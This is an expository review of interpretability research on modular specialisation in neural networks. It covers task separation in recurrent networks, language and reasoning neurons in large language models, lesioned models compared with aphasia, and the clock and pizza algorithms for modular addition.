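### Softplus and tanh networks compared

The main comparison is between Anti and DM1, which Saha and colleagues treat as having no computation in common. In Anti, the network must give the opposite of a single direction, and in DM1 it must compare two strengths. Measured by fractional task variance, 74 per cent of units in softplus networks were specialised for one of these tasks, compared with 30 per cent in tanh networks. The double dissociation index gave the following scores.

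| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Training a reordering of the units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So in the tanh networks, Anti and DM1 are partly separated into different subspaces but almost not at all into different units. A study that examined only single units, for example by counting the neurons that two tasks share in a language model, would miss the separation between subspaces.

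A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the right direction, so a random direction would be correct a fifth of the time. The networks' normal accuracy was above 95 per cent. If each ablation reduced its intended task to random directions and left the other intact, the index would be between about 0.75 and 0.80. The softplus score of 0.73 is close to this range, but the tanh score of 0.47 is well below it, so either the tanh networks separate the tasks incompletely or the method did not find all of the separation.

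Softplus networks scored slightly lower with invertible maps than with rotations, even though every rotation is also an invertible map. Training therefore doesn't always find the best map available, so a better separation may exist even when the score is low.

Training separated Anti and DM1 into different subspaces, even in tanh networks. This is informative because the networks never did the two tasks at the same time, so nothing required the separation.

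### Could the map create the separation?

An invertible map of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might produce an apparent separation in a network that has none.

Saha and colleagues tested this in the ten networks trained on motion and colour. The trained maps had an average index of 0.261. For each trained map, they made 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions, and these averaged 0.0009. New maps trained with the correct answers shuffled averaged 0.010. Neither the flexibility of the maps nor the training procedure was enough by itself to produce the higher index.

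These controls leave open whether a map trained on the correct answers could split one shared computation into two apparent parts. Pairs of overlapping tasks are a more relevant test. Across all the subspace sizes and condition numbers tried, the highest index for any invertible map on DM1 and DlyDM1, which differ only in the delay, was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For DM1 and CtxDM1, it was 0.048 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The maps' failure to separate these pairs is the strongest evidence that the separation between Anti and DM1 comes from the networks.

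However, two tasks can score near zero without using exactly the same parts. DlyDM1 needs everything that DM1 needs, plus a memory. If a network had a separate part for memory, removing it would harm DlyDM1 but not DM1, while removing the part that compares the stimuli would harm both. This is a single dissociation, and its index is zero or close to it. The index can therefore miss the kind of shared computation that Driscoll and colleagues found, unless the experimenter compares the computations directly rather than whole tasks.

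### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in existing vision and language models. For images, they tried to separate content (the objects and their layout) from style (such as texture and colours). They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles and trained Q so that versions of the same scene were close together in one block and images in the same style were close together in the other.

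They tested the blocks on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many had the same style and how many had the same scene. The style ratio is the same-style count in the style block divided by that in the content block. The content ratio is the same-scene count in the content block divided by that in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The results below are for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

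| Type of map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models showed a similar pattern. The main exception was ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, where both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with invertible maps.

For language models, the two properties were grammar and meaning. A sentence's match in the grammar block had the same grammatical template but different words, and its match in the meaning block was a paraphrase. The score measures how much more accurate the intended block was than the other block at finding the match, as a share of the intended block's accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reordering the units gave a score of 0 for both properties. Rotation gave 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and an invertible map gave 0.95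 and 0.79. Shared words may partly explain the scores for meaning, since Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often have many words in common.

Two further controls suggest that the maps did not simply create these separations. In one, with random labels for content and style, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1. In the other, which used handwritten digits in different styles, the method could separate an image's content from its style, but not from the identity of the digit, which the content determines. The flexibility of the maps is still a reason for some caution, since a few had condition numbers of around 10,000.

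The evidence from images and sentences is weaker than the evidence from the recurrent networks because it rests on retrieval. It shows that an observer can read the two properties from different subspaces, but not that the models use those subspaces separately. Saha and colleagues describe these results in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but they did not remove anything or test behaviour afterwards. They propose such a test as a next step in their discussion. For instance, a researcher could remove the content subspace and see whether object recognition gets worse while judgements of texture stay the same.

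### Clustered and mixed neurons in cortex

Recordings from animals have not settled whether cortical neurons form specialised clusters or respond to random mixtures of task variables, which is a form of mixed selectivity. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex of mice. The mice heard two tones, each followed by a delay, and then licked a spout if the tones matched. In the prefrontal area, a classifier trained to identify the first tone during the first delay could also predict the mouse's choice during the second delay, so the same subspace seems to hold memories of both the tone and the choice. The neurons' responses were not randomly mixed, and the best statistical fit had four clusters in the prefrontal area and three in the parietal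 area. The parietal clusters were less specialised, and some carried information about both the tones and the choice. Osako and colleagues silenced individual clusters only in an artificial network trained to reproduce the recordings, so they have not shown that the mice need these clusters for different computations.

*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports that monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks also reuse subspaces between them. Such reuse is compatible with either clustered or mixed neurons. Which of the two develops may depend on whether the tasks are learned together or one after another. Yang and colleagues found specialised clusters in networks that had learned all the tasks together. When they instead trained networks on several tasks in sequence, using a method that protects earlier learning,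 the units developed mixed selectivity similar to that of neurons recorded in monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

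## Language and reasoning neurons in large language models

Yang and colleagues could list every task their recurrent networks had learned. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so researchers pick some tasks and look for the neurons that matter to each. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They conclude that language and three kinds of reasoning depend on largely separate neurons.

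Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" (men) or "this" (man) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 (3) or 130 − 129 (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in a bath (floats) or an iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali has just won a competition (joyful) or lost it (sad) |

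The domains come from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a different network of brain regions. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Han and colleagues assigned many of the tasks to domains by hypothesis, because nobody had tested them in a brain scanner. They used a task with a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They then kept only the pairs it got right.

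### Attribution patching

To test whether a neuron helps a model continue "The keys on the table" with "are", we can run the model on this prompt but give the neuron the value it has on "The key on the table", where the right verb is "is". If the model's preference for "are" falls, the neuron was helping. The smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons, so testing them all this way would take over a million runs for each pair of prompts.

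Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records every neuron's activity at the last token before the answer. The model's preference is its score for "are" minus its score for "is". A single backward calculation, of the kind used in training, then gives the gradient for every neuron, which is how fast the preference changes as that neuron's activity rises. The neuron's attribution score is

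(activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient.

Four made-up neurons show what the score picks out.

| Neuron | Activity on "keys" | Activity on "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Neuron A distinguishes singular from plural and affects the verb, so swapping its value would lower the preference by about 0.8. Neuron B makes the same distinction but does not affect the verb. Neuron C affects the verb but is equally active on both prompts. Neuron D pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

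Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task. They ignored negative totals and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

### Overlap and ablation

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each task had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 229 neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Two random sets of this size would share about one neuron. So tasks in different domains share many more neurons than chance would predict, but even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

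A clustering program given only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers set the program to make four groups, so the result supports the boundaries they drew between domains but not the number of domains.

They then tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and set those neurons to their values on the second task's alternative prompts. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

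| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average of 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, the only domain where the difference in ablation effects was not statistically significant. All six models showed the overall pattern.

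This type of ablation could make domains look more separate than they are. The prompts "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same grammar, so a neuron that responds to plurals will have nearly the same value on both. Swapping one value for the other does almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to process the problem. To check this, we need an ablation that removes the neuron's activity.

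Han and colleagues ran such a check in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to zero or to their average values instead of swapping them. Each cell below gives the percentage points of accuracy lost within the domain, then in other domains.

| Domain | Swapped values | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
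| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

When the neurons were set to zero or an average value instead of a swapped one, the domains still separated, so the swap did not create the separation. The losses were much smaller, because a swapped value is evidence for the wrong answer, whereas zero or an average value only removes evidence for the right one. The model still did most of the tasks correctly without these neurons.

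### What the top 0.1 per cent leaves out

Neuron C in the example has a score of zero, but the model may still depend on it. Setting its activation to zero would lower the preference for "are" by about 5 × 0.4 = 2, more than removing neuron A would. Similarly, in an addition task where the prompts differ in one number, a neuron that responds to the plus sign would score zero. Attribution patching can therefore miss neurons that a whole task depends on, just as task variance could in the recurrent networks.

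The scores also cover only the neurons at the last token, leaving out the attention heads and neuron activity at earlier tokens. Because the scores are linear estimates, two neurons that can each substitute for the other may both score near zero, since changing only one of them has little effect. The ablations can show that some selected neurons matter less than their scores suggest, but they cannot identify neurons that the selection missed.

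The cutoff can make two tasks appear to use separate neurons. Suppose each task has one neuron of its own that scores 10, and the two tasks share 100 neurons that each score 1 on both. If we select only the top neuron for each task, the overlap is zero, although the shared neurons together contribute ten times as much to each task as its own neuron does.

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.05 to 5 per cent to see how much the cutoff matters. The overlaps below are averages over the six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with the four domains weighted equally.

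| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the 5 per cent cutoff, a task shares about 25 per cent of its neurons with another task in its domain and about 19 per cent with a task in a different domain. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only part of the increase, because two random sets of this size would share 5 per cent of their neurons. Many moderately important neurons must therefore serve several domains.

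These neurons also affect behaviour. Widening the cutoff from 0.1 to 5 per cent adds about 25 points to the loss within domains and 15 points to the loss across them. The loss within domains is still 2.6 times the loss across them, so some specialisation remains. Specialisation is best described as a gradient, with the most specialised neurons at the top of the ranking and increasingly shared ones below.

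Han and colleagues also looked at what Qwen2.5-32B wrote after they set the top 5 per cent of neurons for one domain to zero. They asked it how a rubber band would change if left in a hot car. The model gave the right physics in faulty English without its language neurons, and wrong physics in good English without its physical reasoning neurons. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, though it comes from a single example chosen for illustration.

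### Could shared vocabulary explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain may share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. For example, social reasoning prompts mention people and feelings, and physical reasoning prompts mention objects and materials.

Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks according to four measures of similarity between prompts. Grouping by word frequencies gave an agreement score of 0.12 with the four domains. The best measure used SBERT, a network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It scored 0.39, well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap.

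In their regression, two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure of similarity was used. The extra overlap was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similarity of meaning may therefore account for a substantial part of the pattern, and a better measure of it might account for more.

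The controls compare only the prompts, so they do not rule out an effect of similar answers. All the arithmetic tasks have numerical answers. A neuron that favours one digit over another could therefore rank highly in several of them because of what the model has to write, even if the model works out the answers in different ways.

A further control used GPT-2 small, a much weaker model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 per cent of language pairs, but in only 3 per cent of formal, 5 per cent of physical and 9 per cent of social reasoning pairs. The reasoning figures are below chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the wording of the prompts were enough to produce the four domains, we would expect them to appear in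 GPT-2 too.

GPT-2 is not an ideal control, though. It has only about 37,000 neurons, so the top 0.1 per cent is 37 neurons per task. And if a model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, there is little difference for attribution patching to measure. An early checkpoint of a large model might be a better test, if it already represented the meanings of the words but could not yet do the tasks.

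### Domain-specific neurons can be polysemantic

A neuron can be critical to one of the four domains and still respond to unrelated things. The 46 tasks cover a small part of what a language model does, so a neuron that ranks highly for addition might also respond to chess notation or cooking recipes, which none of the tasks involve. It could also be active during the language tasks without being counted as critical to them, if its activity is the same on both prompts or has no effect on the answer.

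Setting the formal reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.7 points on average, so few of them can be essential to the other tasks tested. This limits how much the four domains can share these neurons, but the ablations did not test the model's other abilities. A neuron may also be polysemantic within its domain, for example by responding to both multiplication and Python loops. Researchers who interpret the latents of sparse autoencoders examine what each latent responds to, but Han and colleagues did not do this for individual neurons.

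### Studies that found less separation

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most reliably to the sentences. Setting these units to zero badly damaged language in all ten models they tried this on. Gemma-2B, for example, had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but afterwards it produced nonsense. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

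The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and specialised social units in four. They used only ten stories of each kind and one benchmark per domain, so weak localisation may explain the mixed results.

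They also report that a model without its language units cannot understand its prompts, and so cannot do any task posed in words. But Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning. The two studies mean different things by language units. The first contrasts sentences with non-words, which can select anything a model uses to read a sentence. Han and colleagues contrast "key" with "keys", which selects neurons that track the difference between singular and plural, and a model could lose those neurons and still understand an arithmetic problem.

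Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared two groups of five tasks in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* The formal tasks concern the form of language, such as verb agreement and plurals of made-up words. The functional tasks use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the values of everything outside it with values from an alternative prompt.

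The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for pairs with one of each. These overlaps are little evidence that a single set of parts serves all the formal tasks and no others.

Hanna and colleagues also measured how well one task's circuit could do another task, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with an alternative prompt. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 in one direction between the two groups and 0.05 in the other. All these circuits were poor substitutes for each other, but clustering by this measure put the formal tasks in their own group. This result supports some separation between language and other tasks, which Han and colleagues also found.

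### Models, tasks or method

The three studies seem to disagree mostly because they use "unit" for different things and select their units in different ways.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What they compared | How they selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Up to 13 billion | Values passed between blocks of layers | Larger response to one type of text than another |
| Hanna and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | Mainly connections between attention heads and whole layers of neurons | Enough to do one task |
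| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 billion | Neurons inside those layers | Largest estimated effect on one task |

Han and colleagues found a 9.9 per cent overlap between language tasks, which is fairly close to the median of 15 per cent in Hanna and colleagues' study. The studies differ more on the overlap between language and other tasks, which was 1 per cent in Han and colleagues' study and 11 per cent in Hanna and colleagues'. Hanna and colleagues' main analysis treats a whole layer of neurons as one part, and every circuit included every such layer. Two tasks could therefore use different neurons in the same layer and still have overlapping circuits. The study's circuits also have to be nearly complete, so they include shared parts that a list of the top 0.1 per cent can leave out.

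Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with what they call neurons and found low overlap between nearly all tasks. These "neurons" are the individual values in the output of an attention head or layer, not the neurons inside it. AlKhamissi and colleagues' units are also values that pass between layers. As with word embeddings, features are less likely to line up with such values than with the neurons that Han and colleagues studied. Behaviours may therefore be separated only in subspaces of these values, as grammar and meaning are in GPT-2 XL.

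Hanna and colleagues raise a different objection to the ablations by AlKhamissi and colleagues. Some units in language models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and disturbing them can ruin a model's performance on everything. If the language units included a few of these, the damage from ablating the set would not show that the language units are specialised for language. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the selection favours such units because they are so active. This is doubtful, because the selection statistic divides the difference in activity by its variability, so multiplying a unit's activity by 20 would not change its rank. The set could still contain some of these units for other reasons, and a few would be enough to do the damage.

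The choice of tasks also matters. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so we would expect them to share neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports such sharing between kinds of grammatical agreement. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks are more varied. Hanna and colleagues' functional group also mixes abilities that Han and colleagues would treat separately, and three tasks in it that involve keeping track of a situation overlapped more, with an average of 0.27. But arithmetic and comparing years, which both count as formal reasoning, did not overlap much in the one model where Hanna and colleagues tested both.

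The effect of model size is harder to assess. Separation did not clearly increase with size across Han and colleagues' six models. Overlap within domains was 3.5 times the overlap across domains in both the 24-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and 4.3 times in the largest. But they tested no models between GPT-2 and 24 billion parameters, and nearly all the models in the other two studies fall in that range. Running Han and colleagues' method on Hanna and colleagues' models would show whether size makes a difference.

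### Artificial aphasias

Other researchers damage language models and compare the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on speech from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They identified the parts that contributed most to this training, damaged them, and gave the model a text version of a clinical test. This damage caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same size.

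The study examined an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the mixture-of-experts model has 64 groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Symptoms were linked to more localised parts in this model than in the ordinary one. But its designers had already divided its neurons into groups, so only the results from the ordinary model can show whether separate parts arise without such a division.

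Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* and found less resemblance to patients. They damaged five models with about a billion parameters by setting some or all of the weights in one matrix to zero. Another language model then checked for 21 symptoms in the damaged models' writing and in 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia.

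Damaging the attention weights produced about as many symptoms as damaging the neurons' weights, but the mix of symptoms differed somewhat. Damage to neurons more often led to vague, repetitive or off-topic text, while damage to attention did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The symptoms also varied with depth, and damage to early layers mainly caused problems with grammar and meaning. As Wang and colleagues had reported, some damaged models resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but the mix and overall rate of symptoms were very different from those of patients.

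These results do not contradict the finding that language and reasoning use separate neurons. Roll and colleagues tested only language, and they damaged whole matrices. In the larger models, the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so damaging a matrix there would affect several domains at once. For the same reason, failing to find separate symptoms after such coarse damage would be weak evidence against separate neurons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

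A model can also have specialised parts alongside parts that all its behaviours depend on. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, identified weights that matter for English, Chinese and French, and others that matter mainly for one of them. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of the shared weights in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Zeroing weights specific to one language had milder and more selective effects. The size of the increase may partly reflect how disruptive zeroing is, but the result fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that all their circuits share some parts.

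### Arising without being built in

The six models that Han and colleagues studied have no neurons reserved in advance for arithmetic or grammar. Their main training objective, predicting the next token, doesn't reward keeping domains separate. If the most important neurons for arithmetic differ from those for grammar, that difference must have developed during training.

One proposed reason that brains specialise is that using a few dedicated neurons for each task saves energy. Han and colleagues argue that this cannot be the full explanation, since the models' training does not penalise active neurons. They suggest that separation prevents interference. A sentence in a detective novel can require grammar, logic and an understanding of people's motives, and the signals for these could disturb each other if they shared neurons. Sharing neurons could also hinder learning, because a change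 to the weights that improves arithmetic might make grammar worse. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to train several models further on arithmetic alone and see whether those with less separation lose more of their grammar.

The ablations show that six trained models depend on particular neurons for arithmetic, but not that arithmetic needs neurons of its own. That claim would have to hold for every network that can do arithmetic and write grammatical English, including networks that nobody has trained. The six models also share a basic architecture and an objective, so their agreement could reflect what this kind of training tends to produce.

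A single network that did both jobs well without separate neurons would refute the claim. The recurrent tanh networks already learned two much simpler tasks, Anti and DM1, with almost no separation between units. Researchers could test this in language models by adding a term to the training objective that rewards using the same neurons for different domains. If the model still did as well on every task, separate neurons would be unnecessary. If it did worse, separation would probably be useful, though a larger model might manage without it.

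## The same answers from different mechanisms

Agreement among similar language models does not show whether a behaviour determines the mechanism behind it. We can test this by comparing small networks that learned the same task perfectly and whose workings researchers have since analysed. The best-studied such task is adding two numbers modulo p, which means adding them, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

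### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. They worked out from its weights and activations that it places each number on a circle and adds the angles, a mechanism now known as the clock.

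With p = 12, each number is 30° further round the circle than the one before. To compute 10 + 3, the network starts from the points at 300° and 90°, whose cosines and sines are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). Two trigonometric identities then give the point for the sum of the angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

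The result, 390°, is the same point as 30°, which stands for 1, so the network never has to subtract 12. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its point and the one at 30°. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.866.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next best. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network makes up for this imprecision by using several circles, each with a different step. In the example with 12 numbers, suppose a second circle places each number 150° further round than the one before. The scores from the two circles then add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

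The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each mostly followed the frequency of a single circle, so several groups of neurons can contribute to even one behaviour. The loss rose significantly when the researchers removed any one circle's contribution from the output scores, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only the five circles' contributions.

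### Averaging points

The clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of one number by those of the other, which a transformer's attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They held the attention constant in one of them, so that it always combined the two numbers in the same proportions. That network also learned the task, but by a different mechanism, which they call the pizza.

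The pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. In general, if w is the angle between one number and the next, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the outer brackets points towards half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. For example, 0 + 1 and 6 + 7 both equal 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie in opposite directions, at 15° and 195°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line.

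To identify the line, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A simple version doubles the angle t by using |cos t| − |sin t| as an approximation of cos 2t. For 10 + 3, this gives a point at about 27°, which is closer to 30°, the angle of the right answer, than to the angle of any other number. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this calculation in the trained network.

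The two mechanisms give an answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. But it changes that answer's lead over the runner-up, as three sums with the answer 1 show.

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock score for 1 | Clock lead | Pizza score for 1 | Pizza lead |
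|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.966 | 0.129 |
| 2 + 11 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.707 | 0.095 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

A larger lead gives the right answer a higher probability. The clock therefore gives the right answer the same probability in all three sums, while the pizza gives it a lower probability the further apart the two numbers are on the circle. The pizza fails completely when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although the answers are 8 and 10.

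No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle when p is odd, but some pairs come close. On one of the pizza network's circles, each number is 17 places further round than the one before, and the extra factor is only 0.03 for numbers that differ by 26. For the same pairs, the factor is 0.53 and 0.34 on two of the network's other circles, so using several circles can compensate for the pairs on which one circle is weak. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with six. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

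### What accuracy cannot distinguish

Both complete networks answer every sum correctly, so a test of accuracy cannot tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues used two finer measures.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. It is the average standard deviation within groups of such pairs, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. If a network implemented the pizza algorithm exactly, the difference would determine the score, so the measure would be 0. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

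Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and to the same change in the second's. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the response to a change in one depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

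Gradient symmetricity requires access to the embeddings, but distance irrelevance can be calculated from the output scores alone. Someone with only those scores could therefore reject the clock formula for the pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of that network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula only 75.4 per cent. Measuring behaviour in more detail can thus rule out mechanisms that accuracy alone cannot. It is less useful for confirming a mechanism, because a whole family of calculations would produce the pizza formula's dependence on a − b, as Zhong and colleagues also proved.

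As the strength of attention increased from one design to the other, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks in between may use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had embeddings that formed clear circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. In some of the rest, the embeddings formed a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

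### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only the number 10 fits both.

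McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with a prime modulus, even though it has no smaller factors. A neuron that follows one circle is active only for answers that are close together on that circle, which narrows down the candidates. Neurons on other circles narrow them down differently, and the right answer is the one that fits them all. The researchers found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They present it as an abstract algorithm that clock and pizza circuits carry out through different mechanisms, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store it differently.

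Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not arise naturally in trained networks. They looked at the weighted sums that neurons compute before the ReLU. In most first-layer neurons, this sum is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are constants specific to the neuron. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron on a circle, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza. If they are independent, the activity keeps the two points separate and needs four dimensions instead of two. When the researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance in a group of neurons from each.

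They also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions of these inputs were very similar for networks with fixed and learned attention, though the small difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the two types have very similar first layers.

However, the paper's own data don't support the conclusion that networks with fixed and learned attention are very close on every measure. Recalculated gradient symmetricity differed greatly between the two types, and the table of results labels the difference "very strong". The values overlapped somewhat, so the measure cannot classify every network correctly, but two groups can overlap and still differ a great deal on average.

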